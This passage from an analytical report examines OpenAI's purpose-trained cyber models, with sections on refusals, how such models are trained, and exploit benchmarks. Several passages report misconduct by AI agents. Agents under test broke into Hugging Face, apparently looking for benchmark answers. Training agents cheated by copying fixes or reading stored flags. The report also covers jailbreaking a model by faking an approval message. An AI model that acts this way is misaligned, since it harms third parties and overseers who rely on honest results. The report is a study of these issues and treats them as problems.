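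OpenAI has stated most of these reasons. It wrote in its August announcement that Sol still refuses some dual-use requests after the screening is removed, and that it trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to address this and to improve performance. It didn't explain why it trained a separate model instead of changing how Sol treats approved users. The explanation for that choice depends on an inference that trained refusals are hard to lift for a single account.

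Many defenders don't need the dangerous output. The maintainers of the picture library can patch the caption bug without seeing an exploit. OpenAI said in May that more specialised access becomes relevant only when authorised work still runs into refusals, and gave red teaming and penetration testing as examples. At that time, its safeguards for approved users of GPT-5.5 still blocked stealth, persistence (keeping a foothold after a break-in) and credential theft as malicious activity. A red team that emulates a real intruder may need to do all three with the owner's permission. So some authorised testers do need this output, but they are a fairly small group of specialists.

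Some researchers argue that refusals do little even against attackers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that these researchers feel the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The strength of this objection depends on how good those open models are. Refusing an intruder still denies them something valuable if the open models are much weaker than Astra, but refusals mostly hinder defenders if the open models are nearly as good. Either way, the objection supports giving more people access to a model that doesn't refuse this work, but doesn't settle whether that model needs its own weights.

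The claim that a prompt can't prove permission is hard to dispute. An intruder can forge the contract that a tester would paste in, and the model can't check with the owner. Better proof is possible outside the prompt. For example, the provider could ask the owner to place a code on a website, and the harness could check for it before the agent starts work. This would show that somebody controls the site, but not that they, or the companies hosting their data, agreed to a destructive test. The check would also be useful only if the model had learned to act on the result, so the trained refusals would still need to be addressed.

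A provider can use identity checks to verify who is using a model, but a verified penetration tester can still point it at the wrong company. In May OpenAI wrote that wider access would require more confidence in who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. Targets are harder to verify when the customer is itself a supplier. Axios reported that firms such as IBM and CrowdStrike may build the Daybreak models into their own products and services. OpenAI would then have to rely partly on those firms to know whose systems the model is testing.

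Approved users can also misuse their access or lose control of their accounts. OpenAI acknowledged in August that models with reduced safeguards carry additional misuse risks. An ordinary Sol account completes 1.5% of the advanced requests, while a Daybreak Red account with GPT-5.6-Cyber completes 95%, which gives an idea of what a thief would gain. The Vanguard USA reports that, according to OpenAI, "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, so someone will probably lose control of an account eventually.

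A provider can make misuse harder and easier to trace. OpenAI now requires hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts. Help Net Security reported that the purpose-trained GPT-6 Cyber launched with protections against stolen credentials and checks that block high-risk cyber assistance. An approved company has also signed legal statements and can lose its access. These measures probably deter most customers from deliberate abuse, but they would do less to stop a thief who briefly uses a stolen account.

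Reducing refusals also carries a risk when users are honest, because a trained refusal might stop an agent from attacking something nobody asked it to attack. Shivam (2026), in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*, reported that the models that broke into Hugging Face were Sol and a more capable pre-release model, both of which OpenAI was testing with reduced cyber refusals. They were apparently looking for the solutions to a benchmark. It is unclear whether ordinary refusals would have prevented the break-in, because refusals mainly concern what a user asks for, and no user had asked for this. But the incident is a reason to be wary of treating refusals as only an inconvenience to testers.

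Goller thinks model guardrails were never the place to control such agents. He wants companies to watch what an agent is doing and limit what it can reach, and he says this enforcement "lives in your infrastructure, not in the model". Digital Trends' *AI agents are already breaking the rules in cyber tests* similarly describes OpenAI as relying more on deciding who gets access and less on expecting the model to refuse. That description fits Daybreak Red but not what OpenAI does for everyone else, since Sol with ordinary access completed almost none of the advanced requests.

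### One model with two behaviours

The most serious alternative to a separate model is a single model that treats approved users differently. A provider could build this in two ways.

The simpler way is to release one set of weights with two levels of system-level safeguards, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. This works for testers only if the refusals they meet come from those safeguards. Most of Sol's came from its training instead, as the 2% for Daybreak Blue shows. OpenAI could have trained Sol to refuse less and relied on the classifier to protect the public. Approved testers would then need only a change of setting. But ordinary access would have one strong layer of protection instead of two, which in the earlier example would let through one harmful request in ten instead of one in a hundred. Whether that is acceptable depends on how good the classifier is.

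The other way is to train the model to help with exploits only when the conversation contains a message confirming verified access. The provider would add this message to each approved conversation, in a place where users can't write, and could then lift the trained refusal for a single account.

Two cases suggest that OpenAI can already do something like this. GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the React exploit that ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write, and the July tests that Shivam described used Sol with reduced refusals, weeks before OpenAI announced GPT-5.6-Cyber. But these cases don't support the alternative if OpenAI used separately trained copies.

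The main worry about a conditional model is that unapproved users might learn to unlock it. Everyone would use the same model, and only a learned condition would hold back its permissive behaviour. Attackers would try to imitate the approval message or persuade the model that it was present. A jailbreak is wording that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse, and developers have trouble preventing jailbreaks even in models without such a condition. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card for those two general-purpose models, which says that OpenAI adjusted their refusal boundaries "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance".

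Separate weights avoid this weakness. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, a page for software developers, lists the tier's purpose-trained models under their own model name and says that customers need separate approval to use them. Ordinary access-control software checks whether an account has permission. A member of the public can't persuade GPT-5.6-Cyber to help, because their requests never reach it. They would have to steal or borrow an approved account.

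This is probably the best reason for a separate model, though OpenAI hasn't given it. But it has limits. The general-purpose model keeps most of the underlying skill, so someone who jailbreaks Astra still gets a very capable assistant for attacks. And anyone who stole a purpose-trained model's weights could make most requests without a jailbreak.

A provider could test the choice between the designs by training a conditional model and a separate permissive model from the same base. It would then give outside experts ordinary access to the conditional model and the unmodified base, and compare how often they obtained working exploits from each. If they succeeded no more often with the conditional model than with the base, the security argument for separate weights would be much weaker. OpenAI's announcements contain no such comparison, so the security concern is plausible but unmeasured.

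### Added skill, cost and delay

OpenAI's remaining reason for offering a separate model is that extra security training makes it more skilled. Testers benefit from that training, but it is not obvious why it should go into a separate model. OpenAI could train its flagship the same way, and defenders who never join Daybreak would then have a better model too.

OpenAI hasn't said why it doesn't add the cyber model's extra skill to its flagship model. One likely reason is that anyone who jailbreaks the flagship could then use that skill. But OpenAI released Astra widely after rating it Critical for cybersecurity, so it clearly doesn't keep all dangerous skills out of its general models. Another possible reason is that training for one kind of work can make a model worse at others. GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter, less detailed vulnerability reports may be a small example, and a provider would not want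 to risk such losses in a model that most customers use for something else.

A separate model also costs money. The provider has to train it, test it for dangerous capabilities, monitor it and support it, all for a much smaller group of customers. OpenAI evaluated GPT-5.6-Cyber against its risk thresholds before the launch but delayed publishing the full system card, so outsiders had less information about the model when it came out.

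Customers also have to pay for GPT-6 Cyber, which costs $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, according to C5N's Spanish-language report *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6 Cyber, una inteligencia artificial capaz de hallar fallas críticas*. An agent that read 50 million tokens and wrote two million while testing the preview service would cost $1,200. That would be expensive for a volunteer who maintains a picture library, though not for a company that would otherwise hire a specialist for a week.

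Testers have also had to wait for purpose-trained models, because work on one can't finish until its base model exists. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.6 on 9 July and released GPT-5.6-Cyber about a month later, on 10 August. GPT-6 Cyber came out on 5 November, nine weeks after Astra began to reach customers.

Meanwhile, the general-purpose models are improving. In the system card that thezvi quotes, OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol "the most capable models we've released for cybersecurity tasks". If that comparison includes GPT-6 Cyber, general-purpose models overtook it within weeks, but OpenAI may have meant only models on general release. OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Cyber at the start of December, which suggests it intends to keep the purpose-trained series close to the flagship.

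A purpose-trained model can lag in skill and still be more useful to testers, because a better model is no use on a task it refuses. Suppose a new flagship model would succeed on 60% of the exploit tasks it attempts but attempts only 10% of them, while an older purpose-trained model succeeds on 45% and attempts 95%. By the score formula, the flagship completes 6% of the tasks and the older model about 43%. A sensible team would use the flagship for code review and patching, where it rarely refuses, and keep the older model for exploits.

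## How a model is trained for security work

OpenAI says it trained its recent cyber models to be more skilled at security work and more willing to do it, but it has published little about how. Other developers have described their training in more detail. Most use one or more of three methods: continued pre-training on security text, fine-tuning on records of solved tasks, and reinforcement learning in which a program checks the result. The methods are usually applied in that order because each builds on what the model has already learned.

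### Security text

In continued pre-training, a developer keeps training an existing model to predict the next piece of text, now on vulnerability advisories, manuals and researchers' write-ups. The model picks up terms and facts, and might learn, for example, that an unchecked length field like the one in the picture library is a classic cause of memory errors.

Cisco built Foundation-Sec-8B, released in 2025, by continuing the pre-training of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights, on about 5.1 billion tokens of security text. Cisco reported that the new model performed as well as Llama 3.1 70B, which is almost nine times as large, on some security tests. These tests mostly measured knowledge, such as whether a model can match the description of a flaw to its category.

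Knowledge of this kind is a poor predictor of whether a model can carry out an attack. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) tested several models on both a multiple-choice security quiz and Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges in which the solver has to break a small program, website or cipher to recover a hidden string called the flag. GPT-5, Qwen3-32B and a specialised model called alias1 all scored between 87% and 89% on the quiz. On Cybench, GPT-5 scored 28%, Qwen3-32B 10% and alias1 31%.

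Training heavily on one subject can also make a model worse at others, so developers usually mix in general material. Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an extra stage after pre-training that combines ordinary text and code with records of agents at work. This stage partly resembles the next method.

### Records of solved tasks

A record, often called a trajectory, contains the commands an agent wrote and the responses it received. Fine-tuning on it makes the model more likely to write the same next command in a similar situation. A record can show how an agent used a debugger to read the memory around a picture file's caption and then changed the file based on what it found, whereas a manual may only describe the debugger as useful.

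Good records of human testing are scarce because testers rarely save every command and their write-ups tend to leave out the dead ends. To address this, the Cyber-Zero project (2025) had a language model read CTF write-ups and invent the sessions that might have produced them. Models trained on these sessions gained up to 13.1 percentage points on CTF benchmarks, although the invented terminal output may differ from what a real terminal would produce.

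CTF-Dojo (2025) instead built 658 runnable challenges and trained models on 486 records from them, all checked by execution. The models gained up to 11.6 points, and the best one, with 32 billion weights, solved 31.9% of challenges across three benchmarks at the first attempt. The two projects measured gains from different starting points, so their figures can't be used to rank the methods. Because 486 examples are very few from which to learn security work, the training may mostly have taught the models how to work as agents, using security knowledge they already had.

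Li and colleagues (2026) used far more data in *Feyospace-v1*. They fine-tuned three open Qwen models on 164,269 checked records and reported average gains of 23.76% on CyberGym and 10.49% on CTF challenges. One of the three models scored 63.24% on CyberGym, below the 85.6% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5-Cyber in June.

A model that learns only by copying recorded agents gets little practice with its own mistakes. If it malforms the picture file in a way none of them did, the records are little help. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes training an agent to gain root access on Linux machines. It argues that an agent has to act well on its own observations and recover from dead ends, and it uses reinforcement learning for this.

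Fine-tuning can also change how willing a model is to help with security tasks. Training on records of an agent building exploits on request teaches a model both how to build them and to comply with such requests. A developer could probably make a model more permissive with fairly few of these records, but would have trouble using them to make it more skilled without also making it more permissive.

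### Rewards from a checking program

In reinforcement learning the model trains on its own attempts, including the bad ones. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6, a family of general-purpose models with open weights, made 16 attempts at each task during training. In the simplest case an attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails, and the training uses the difference from the group's average:

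advantage of an attempt = its reward − average reward of the group

If four of the 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25. Each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75, so training makes its text more likely, and each failing attempt has an advantage of −0.25, so training makes its text less likely. If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Xiaomi discards these groups.

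Reinforcement learning of this kind is therefore best at making a model reliable at things it can already do occasionally. If the base model never turns the caption crash into an exploit, there is no success for training to reinforce. This is one reason so much of a purpose-trained model's skill comes from its base.

The check can be any test a program can run. *Minerva* (2026) applies the method to threat intelligence, the study of attackers and their techniques, by comparing a model's answers with the correct identifiers and giving partial credit for near misses. *Pentest-R1* (2025) first trained a model on more than 500 written walkthroughs of penetration tests and then had it practise in live CTF challenges. The model solved 15.0% of Cybench without hints, a good result for an open model at the time.

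Long tasks are harder to reward. A penetration test may take hundreds of commands, and a single reward at the end gives little indication of which ones helped. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* rewards an agent for reaching root, and for doing so in few rounds or at low cost, but gives nothing for partial progress because its researchers had no reliable program to recognise it. An agent that found the right weakness but mistyped the last command would earn no more outcome reward than one that made no progress.

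Vulnerability reproduction suits the method better. OSS-Fuzz, a service that fuzzes open-source software, supplies tens of thousands of confirmed bugs, and rerunning each crash automatically takes little compute. But Xiaomi rejected the before-and-after comparison that CyberGym uses, because it sometimes accepts the wrong flaw or rejects a correct input. Such errors matter more in training, where they teach the model to do the wrong thing, than in a benchmark, where a few of them shift the score only slightly.

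Xiaomi's check instead compares the crash with the original sanitizer report. An input passes only if it causes the same type of memory error at the same place in the project's own code. The agent's instructions include the error type and location, and it also gets the source code and a compiled program to run. The check is stricter than accepting any crash that the patch removes, but it could still accept an input that triggers a different flaw of the same type in the same function.

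### Shortcuts and lost skills

An agent sometimes earns the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In Xiaomi's coding tasks, agents that had to repair an old version of a library sometimes downloaded a newer release and copied the fix. The tests passed, so training would have encouraged agents to keep copying fixes.

Xiaomi cut off network access, deleted later versions from the project history and removed leftover files that might reveal the answer. It then had a separate agent look for remaining shortcuts, which found many that the engineers had missed. Xiaomi repeated the cleaning until the agent found no more. During the main training run, auditors still confirmed cheating in some attempts, though always in fewer than 2%. That figure excludes any cheating they failed to recognise.

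CTF challenges have their own obvious shortcut, since the flag is a string that may be stored in a file. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were apparently also trying to get the answers to a benchmark, as one might expect from a model rewarded in training for its results and not for how it got them.

Skills that the reward ignores can also get worse. A coding model that Xiaomi trained on test results alone increasingly made changes beyond what the task required. A version whose training also graded the quality of each solution made smaller, more precise changes. In penetration testing, a reward based only on capturing flags has a similar problem, because an agent that goes outside the agreed scope gets the same reward as one that stays within it.

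Security training may also have reduced the general security knowledge of the alias models, which are made by the Spanish company Alias Robotics. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues reported that alias1 scored higher than alias0 on Cybench (31% versus 14%) but lower on SecEval, a knowledge test (72% versus 78%). If the company also changed the base model, that could explain part of both differences.

One way to limit such losses is to train on many kinds of work at once. Security tasks made up only 4% of the reinforcement learning for *MiMo-V2.6*. Each training step had 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, so it still included roughly a thousand security attempts. Xiaomi said all the reinforcement learning for the larger model cost $2.6 million. A provider can evidently add security training to its main model, so OpenAI's choice to put more of it in a separate model isn't technically necessary.

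### The alias family against general models

Alias Robotics has released four specialised models and tested them and 17 general-purpose models on the same 33 Cybench challenges. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) counted a challenge as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Each attempt could use up to 300 interactions, and each challenge was limited to 245 minutes and $40 in model fees. The table compares each alias model with the best scorer among the tested general-purpose models that came out in an earlier month.

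| Specialised model | Solved, of 33 | Best earlier general model | Solved, of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| alias0 (May 2025) | 6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 7 |
| alias1 (October 2025) | 14 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 16 |
| alias2 (January 2026) | 25 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 27 |
| alias2-mini (March 2026) | 16 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 27 |

The specialised models went from solving six challenges to 25 in eight months. But general models improved just as fast, and when each specialised model was released, a general model was already one or two challenges ahead. Gaps that small mean little, since Claude Opus 4.6 solved 24, three fewer than its predecessor. The first three alias models seem to have been about level with the best general models of their time.

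That would be a good result for a small company if it started from much weaker base models, but not if it started from strong ones. The comparison doesn't identify the base models, so it can't show how much the security training added. The company also ran the tests itself. Its customers may have other reasons to choose an alias model. For example, alias2-mini runs entirely on the customer's own computers, so details of a client's security weaknesses stay there.

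Other Cybench figures are even harder to compare. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* shows the best general models' scores rising from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, but many of those scores come from developers who used different subsets of the challenges. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 100%, a score reported by Anthropic itself. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses 39 challenges and averages three runs instead of counting the best one.

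Solutions to many Cybench challenges are also public, so a model may have read them in pre-training. Irregular keeps private challenges for this reason. General models scored near zero on the hardest private challenges until mid-2025 and about 60% a few months later, so memorised solutions can't explain all of the improvement.

### The harness as a confound

A harness can change a score as much as a new model does. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues, 2026) tested alias2-mini on the 33 Cybench challenges in five harnesses, with one run per challenge and the same time limits. The model solved 15 challenges in each of two coding harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, 10 in each of two simpler harnesses, and seven in Alias Robotics' own harness, CAI. The eight-challenge difference between the best and worst results is the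 same as that between alias0 and alias1.

Some of this comes from limits built into the harnesses. CAI stopped after 100 turns. It was also supposed to stop at $10 per run, but that cap can't have worked, because the 33 runs cost $727 in total. The harnesses also failed on different challenges. When agents in four of the harnesses worked in parallel and shared their findings, they solved 19 challenges.

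Sanz-Gómez and colleagues report a larger effect, saying that the right pairing of model and harness makes up to a 2.6-fold difference. The figure comes from contests where two agents attack each other's machines while defending their own. Alias1 in CAI scored 751 points, more than 2.6 times as many as the next best agent. But each rival harness ran its own model, so the contests don't show how much of the difference came from the model and how much from the harness. They also used only two machines, both rated very easy. The 751 points were alias1's best scores across four matches, while each rival played only one. On average, alias1 in CAI took 69.6% of the available points and the next best agents took 42.6%, a ratio of about 1.6.

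CAI did worse than Claude Code and Codex when the model was held fixed. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks were different, but the 2.6 figure isn't evidence that CAI is a better harness.

The tools in the test environment also affect success. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* (2026) tested ten models from seven providers on the 200 challenges of NYU CTF Bench. Moving the agents from Ubuntu, an ordinary version of Linux, to Kali Linux with over 100 security tools installed raised success by 9.5 percentage points. The choice of model was the other main influence, and Claude 4.5 Opus scored highest. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) attributes an earlier rise in success on the same benchmark, from 13.5% to 19.0%, to dividing the work among three agents.

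Extra attempts also help, by an amount that differs between models. In *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026), GPT-6 Astra made four attempts at each of 262 reverse-engineering tasks. It solved all but two (over 99%) at least once, but only about 88% of its individual attempts succeeded. A tester who can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one gets a success rate closer to the lower figure. Spending limits also vary widely. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) stops each attempt at $3, while Alias Robotics allowed $40 per challenge.

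The confusion between model and harness affects wider claims about AI and hacking. According to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, people with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025 found harder CTF challenges very difficult, but people without security expertise can now solve all of them with agents. These agents combine newer models with a harness, and both changes presumably helped.

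A purpose-trained model may learn habits that work only in the harness its developer trained it in, and would then perform better in the developer's tests than in a customer's software. Xiaomi trained MiMo in several small harnesses to prevent this. On a coding benchmark, the model's average success rate in three harnesses not used in training rose from about 50% to 66%, so most of what it learned seems to carry over. A security team choosing between GPT-6 Cyber and Astra should still test both in the harness it intends to use.

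### What OpenAI discloses

OpenAI names the base model for most of its cyber models and says in general terms what it trained them for. Its announcements don't include the amount or source of the training data, the harnesses, how it scored attempts, or how much it relied on fine-tuning versus reinforcement learning. These details matter to customers because a model trained mainly on browser exploits might be no better than its base model at testing a company network.

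GPT-5.6-Cyber's longer runs and thinner reports offer some hints about how it was trained. On the reverse-engineering tasks in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, it solved 72.5% within four attempts, against 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used more tokens and met slightly fewer of the tasks' individual objectives. Reinforcement learning that rewarded working exploits and gave little weight to length or reporting could produce this pattern. When Xiaomi trained a coding model on test results alone, the model's attempts also grew rapidly longer. This explanation is only a guess about OpenAI's method, and other kinds of training could have the same effects.

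How much the skill training added is a more important question, and OpenAI could answer it roughly without revealing its methods. It could run both versions of GPT-5.5-Cyber, the permissive preview and the more skilled June release, on ExploitGym and count refusals separately.

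## Tests of vulnerability reproduction and exploit development

OpenAI has compared its cyber models with their base models on tasks involving single flaws, using four public benchmarks (CyberGym, SEC-bench Pro, ExploitGym and ExploitBench) and two of its own tests. In each, an agent works on one piece of software in a closed environment and has to crash it, exploit it or find what is wrong with it. The tests differ in how much the agent is given at the start and what it has to achieve, and a cyber model can score higher than its base model on one test and lower on another.

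### What each benchmark asks for

CyberGym gives an agent a short description of a known flaw and the source code that contains it, and the agent must produce an input that triggers the flaw. For the picture library, the agent would get the paragraph about overlong captions and have to produce the bad file. Wang and colleagues took the flaws from 188 software projects, and in mid-2025 the best agents passed only about 20% of the tasks. A year later, GPT-5.5-Cyber passed 85.6% (Axios, *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*, 2026), which leaves little room for better models to score higher.

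CyberGym's grading errors also matter more now that scores are close together. GPT-5.5-Cyber leads GPT-5.5 by about 57 tasks, fewer than the 89 that Ding and Wu found one model had passed by triggering the wrong flaw. Such passes probably help both models about equally, so they may not explain the lead, but confirming that would require reading the models' inputs.

Running the benchmark also led to the discovery of 34 zero-days and 18 old patches that were incomplete. The benchmark doesn't measure discovery, though, because the agent already knows what to look for. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is a longer version built from 920 flaws in 139 projects. It tests agents on finding a flaw, producing an input that triggers it and writing the patch.

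*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a published report and requires a working input, but its targets are harder. Its 344 flaws come from V8, SpiderMonkey (the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript) and the Linux kernel. Some appear only when two operations happen in a particular order, or when the browser rewrites JavaScript to make it faster. To trigger these, an agent has to arrange a precise sequence of events.

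In SEC-bench Pro, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded on the two browser engines, according to a note in the bibliography of *ExploitBench* (2026). The judge may detect that an input triggers a different flaw from the one reported, which a plain crash test can't do, but it may also make mistakes. Lee and colleagues found that different grading choices changed the results, so SEC-bench Pro scores are comparable only if they were graded the same way.

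Each task in *ExploitGym* (2026) starts with an input that already triggers a flaw, which is roughly where a CyberGym task ends. The agent must turn that input into a working exploit, which in OpenAI's version means one that can run code the attacker chooses. The benchmark has 898 tasks based on real flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, and its designers can switch security protections on or off for each task. In their own tests in May, Claude Mythos Preview built exploits for 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 for 120. Models still had some success with widely used protections on.

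Because the agent gets the triggering input for free, a high ExploitGym score doesn't mean that a model can find or reproduce flaws. The test has also proved hard to contain. OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym in July when they broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI has since rebuilt it in isolated environments with strict monitoring. (A variant called ExploitGym Honeypot measures whether a model attacks things outside its assignment.)

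ExploitBench covers only V8 and requires a full exploit of a known flaw. V8 runs the JavaScript on almost every page that a Chrome user opens, so a working exploit is valuable. Google's v8CTF programme pays $10,000 for the first valid exploit of each bug in each released version. In August OpenAI called ExploitBench harder than ExploitGym because the agent gets less information about the flaw and more protections stay on, including V8's walled-off memory area (the V8 sandbox). The benchmark's obvious weakness is that a model could become very good at defeating V8's particular defences without getting better at attacking anything else.

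Both of OpenAI's own tests involve finding flaws. In the zero-day test, a model gets the current release of an open-source project and must produce exploits with the greatest possible impact and a technical write-up. OpenAI scores the severity and impact of the model's findings, how accurately the model rated them, and the quality of the write-up. Accurate ratings help maintainers decide what to fix first.

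The report-writing test gives a model a project with a known flaw and an open-ended instruction to find vulnerabilities. The model earns points for finding severe flaws, known or new, that the maintainers could act on, and for a working proof of concept and a good report. Both this test and the zero-day test are closer to a researcher's job than the public benchmarks are. But outsiders can't repeat either test, and the zero-day test can't measure what share of flaws a model missed because nobody knows how many a current release contains.

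### Each cyber model against its own base

Running a cyber model and its base on the same version of a test gives the clearest evidence about the extra training. The table lists these pairs and, for GPT-5.6-Cyber, shows which model did better.

| Models | Test | Purpose-trained model | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.5 (June) | CyberGym | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| | SEC-bench Pro | 69.8% | 63.1% |
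| | ExploitGym, earlier implementation | 39.5% | 25.95% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | ExploitGym, new implementation | Better | Worse |
| | Finding zero-days and rating their severity | Better | Worse |
| | Finding flaws and writing reports | Worse | Better |
| | ExploitBench, 300 turns | Worse | Better |
| | ExploitBench, 600 turns | Closer to its base than at 300 turns | |
| GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6 Astra (November) | ExploitGym, new implementation | 48.5% | 42.4% |

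In June, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored higher than its base model, GPT-5.5, by 3.8 points on CyberGym, 6.7 on SEC-bench Pro (according to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*) and 13.55 on ExploitGym. Measured by the share of GPT-5.5's failures that disappeared, the improvement was about even, at 21% on CyberGym and 18% on each of the other two. GPT-5.5 had failed far more of the ExploitGym tasks, which left more room to improve, so the larger point gain there doesn't necessarily mean that the training concentrated on exploits. Some of the improvement could still come from fewer refusals.

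GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym but lost to it on ExploitBench. This mixed result is harder to explain, because both benchmarks test exploit-building and include V8, so training that made a model better at exploits in general should have helped on both.

This is partly because GPT-5.6-Cyber works longer than Sol. OpenAI ran every model at its highest publicly available reasoning level, so some of the lead on ExploitGym may come from using more compute per task. ExploitBench's 300-turn limit reduces that advantage, and doubling the limit narrowed the gap but did not close it.

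The rest may come from the model's training. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6-Cyber improved on some specialised tasks "that we directly trained for". If those tasks resembled ExploitGym's, where the agent starts with a crash and plenty of information, the model may have had less practice at the investigation that ExploitBench requires. This is speculative, but OpenAI could test it by giving both models the same V8 flaws and the same number of tokens, and varying how much information they start with.

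The two discovery tests also gave different results, even though OpenAI grades the write-up in both. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better when the instructions asked for the greatest possible impact and worse when they were open-ended. OpenAI thinks the model's shorter reports lowered its score on the open-ended test. This matters little to a penetration tester who will rewrite everything for the client, but a volunteer maintainer who has to understand the caption bug from the model's report alone would probably prefer Sol's.

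GPT-6 Cyber scored 6.1 points higher on ExploitGym than Astra, its base model, which means it solved about 14% more tasks. If OpenAI's new implementation keeps all 898 tasks, the lead is about 55 tasks, and a lead that large would rarely occur by chance. If it uses a subset of 200 tasks, a 6.1-point lead could easily be due to chance. The lead is believable either way, because Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Cyber also did better on most other security tests.

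### Comparisons between generations

ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* quotes OpenAI as claiming a 51% relative improvement for GPT-6 Cyber on ExploitGym, from 32.1% to 48.5%. This headline figure is much larger than 14%, but it compares GPT-6 Cyber with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which had a different base model.

Most of the improvement was already present in the general-purpose Astra, which scored 10 points higher than GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI reported that Sol scored lower than GPT-5.6-Cyber, which benefited from security training, so the base models improved by more than 10 points from Sol to Astra.

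The June scores don't belong in this sequence because they come from the earlier implementation of ExploitGym. When OpenAI ran both models on the new implementation, GPT-5.6-Cyber scored higher than GPT-5.5-Cyber, even though GPT-5.5-Cyber's 39.5% in June is above GPT-5.6-Cyber's 32.1%. If the 32.1% comes from the new implementation, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored below 32.1% on it, so the change of implementation lowered its score by more than seven points.

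An agent has fewer ways to cheat in the isolated, monitored version, which could account for some of the drop. New time limits, tools or protections could also lower scores.

The earlier figures were just as sensitive, as GPT-5.5's scores show. The model solved 120 of 898 tasks (13.4%) in the May paper, but OpenAI reported 25.95% in June, which matches 233 of 898. If OpenAI ran the full set, GPT-5.5 solved nearly twice as many tasks as in the May paper. The difference of 12.6 points is almost as large as the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber. The higher score may reflect a better harness, more time per task, weaker protections or fewer refusals. An ExploitGym percentage is therefore not much use without another model's score from the same run.

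Comparisons between different companies' models have the same problem. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports a CyberGym score of 83.8% for Anthropic's general-purpose Mythos 5, 1.8 points behind GPT-5.5-Cyber. That gap is about 27 tasks, less than a third of the number of passes for the wrong flaw that Ding and Wu counted in a single run, so the two models are about level on this test.

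### When the answers are public

All four public benchmarks use real, previously reported flaws, so a model's pre-training data may include the answers, as with Cybench. When it does, which researchers call contamination, the model's score overstates how well it would do on a flaw nobody has written about.

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that concerns about contamination led the company to build a second version of the benchmark, with 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a secondary account, puts the model's score on these at 39.0%. Twenty tasks attempted once each and marked pass or fail can only give multiples of 5%, so if the figure is right, OpenAI must have averaged several attempts or given partial credit.

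Contamination may not explain the whole 61-point drop, because the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. OpenAI chose only high-severity ones, and Google keeps strengthening V8's defences, so an exploit for this summer's version may take more work than one for last year's. Comparing older and newer flaws of similar difficulty, perhaps matched by how long human experts took to exploit them, would give a better estimate of the effect of contamination.

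Astra is skilled at exploiting flaws it is unlikely to have memorised. On the newer set, it ran code of its choosing far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did and used far fewer tokens. During the evaluation, it also discovered two zero-days in V8, which can't have come from published reports, and used them as part of an exploit chain. Using them makes the result harder to score, because the test is whether a model can exploit the flaw it was assigned.

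Contamination affects comparisons between a cyber model and its base less than it affects the scores themselves, because both models have the same pre-training and whatever they remember should help both. The exception is when the base model scores 100% from memory, as Astra may have done, because extra training cannot then raise the score. ExploitBench in its original form is therefore no longer useful for comparing Astra with GPT-6 Cyber.

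The second, more worrying exception is that the cyber model may have trained on a benchmark's flaws, or on similar ones, when its base has not. A developer gathering security tasks for training will naturally look at the same public bug trackers that benchmark designers use. The cyber model's lead would then be partly due to familiarity rather than skill. OpenAI may have filtered its training data to prevent this, but it discloses too little for outsiders to tell. Flaws that nobody knew about until the model found them avoid this problem, so OpenAI's work on V8, Linux and Firefox is worth examining closely.

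### V8

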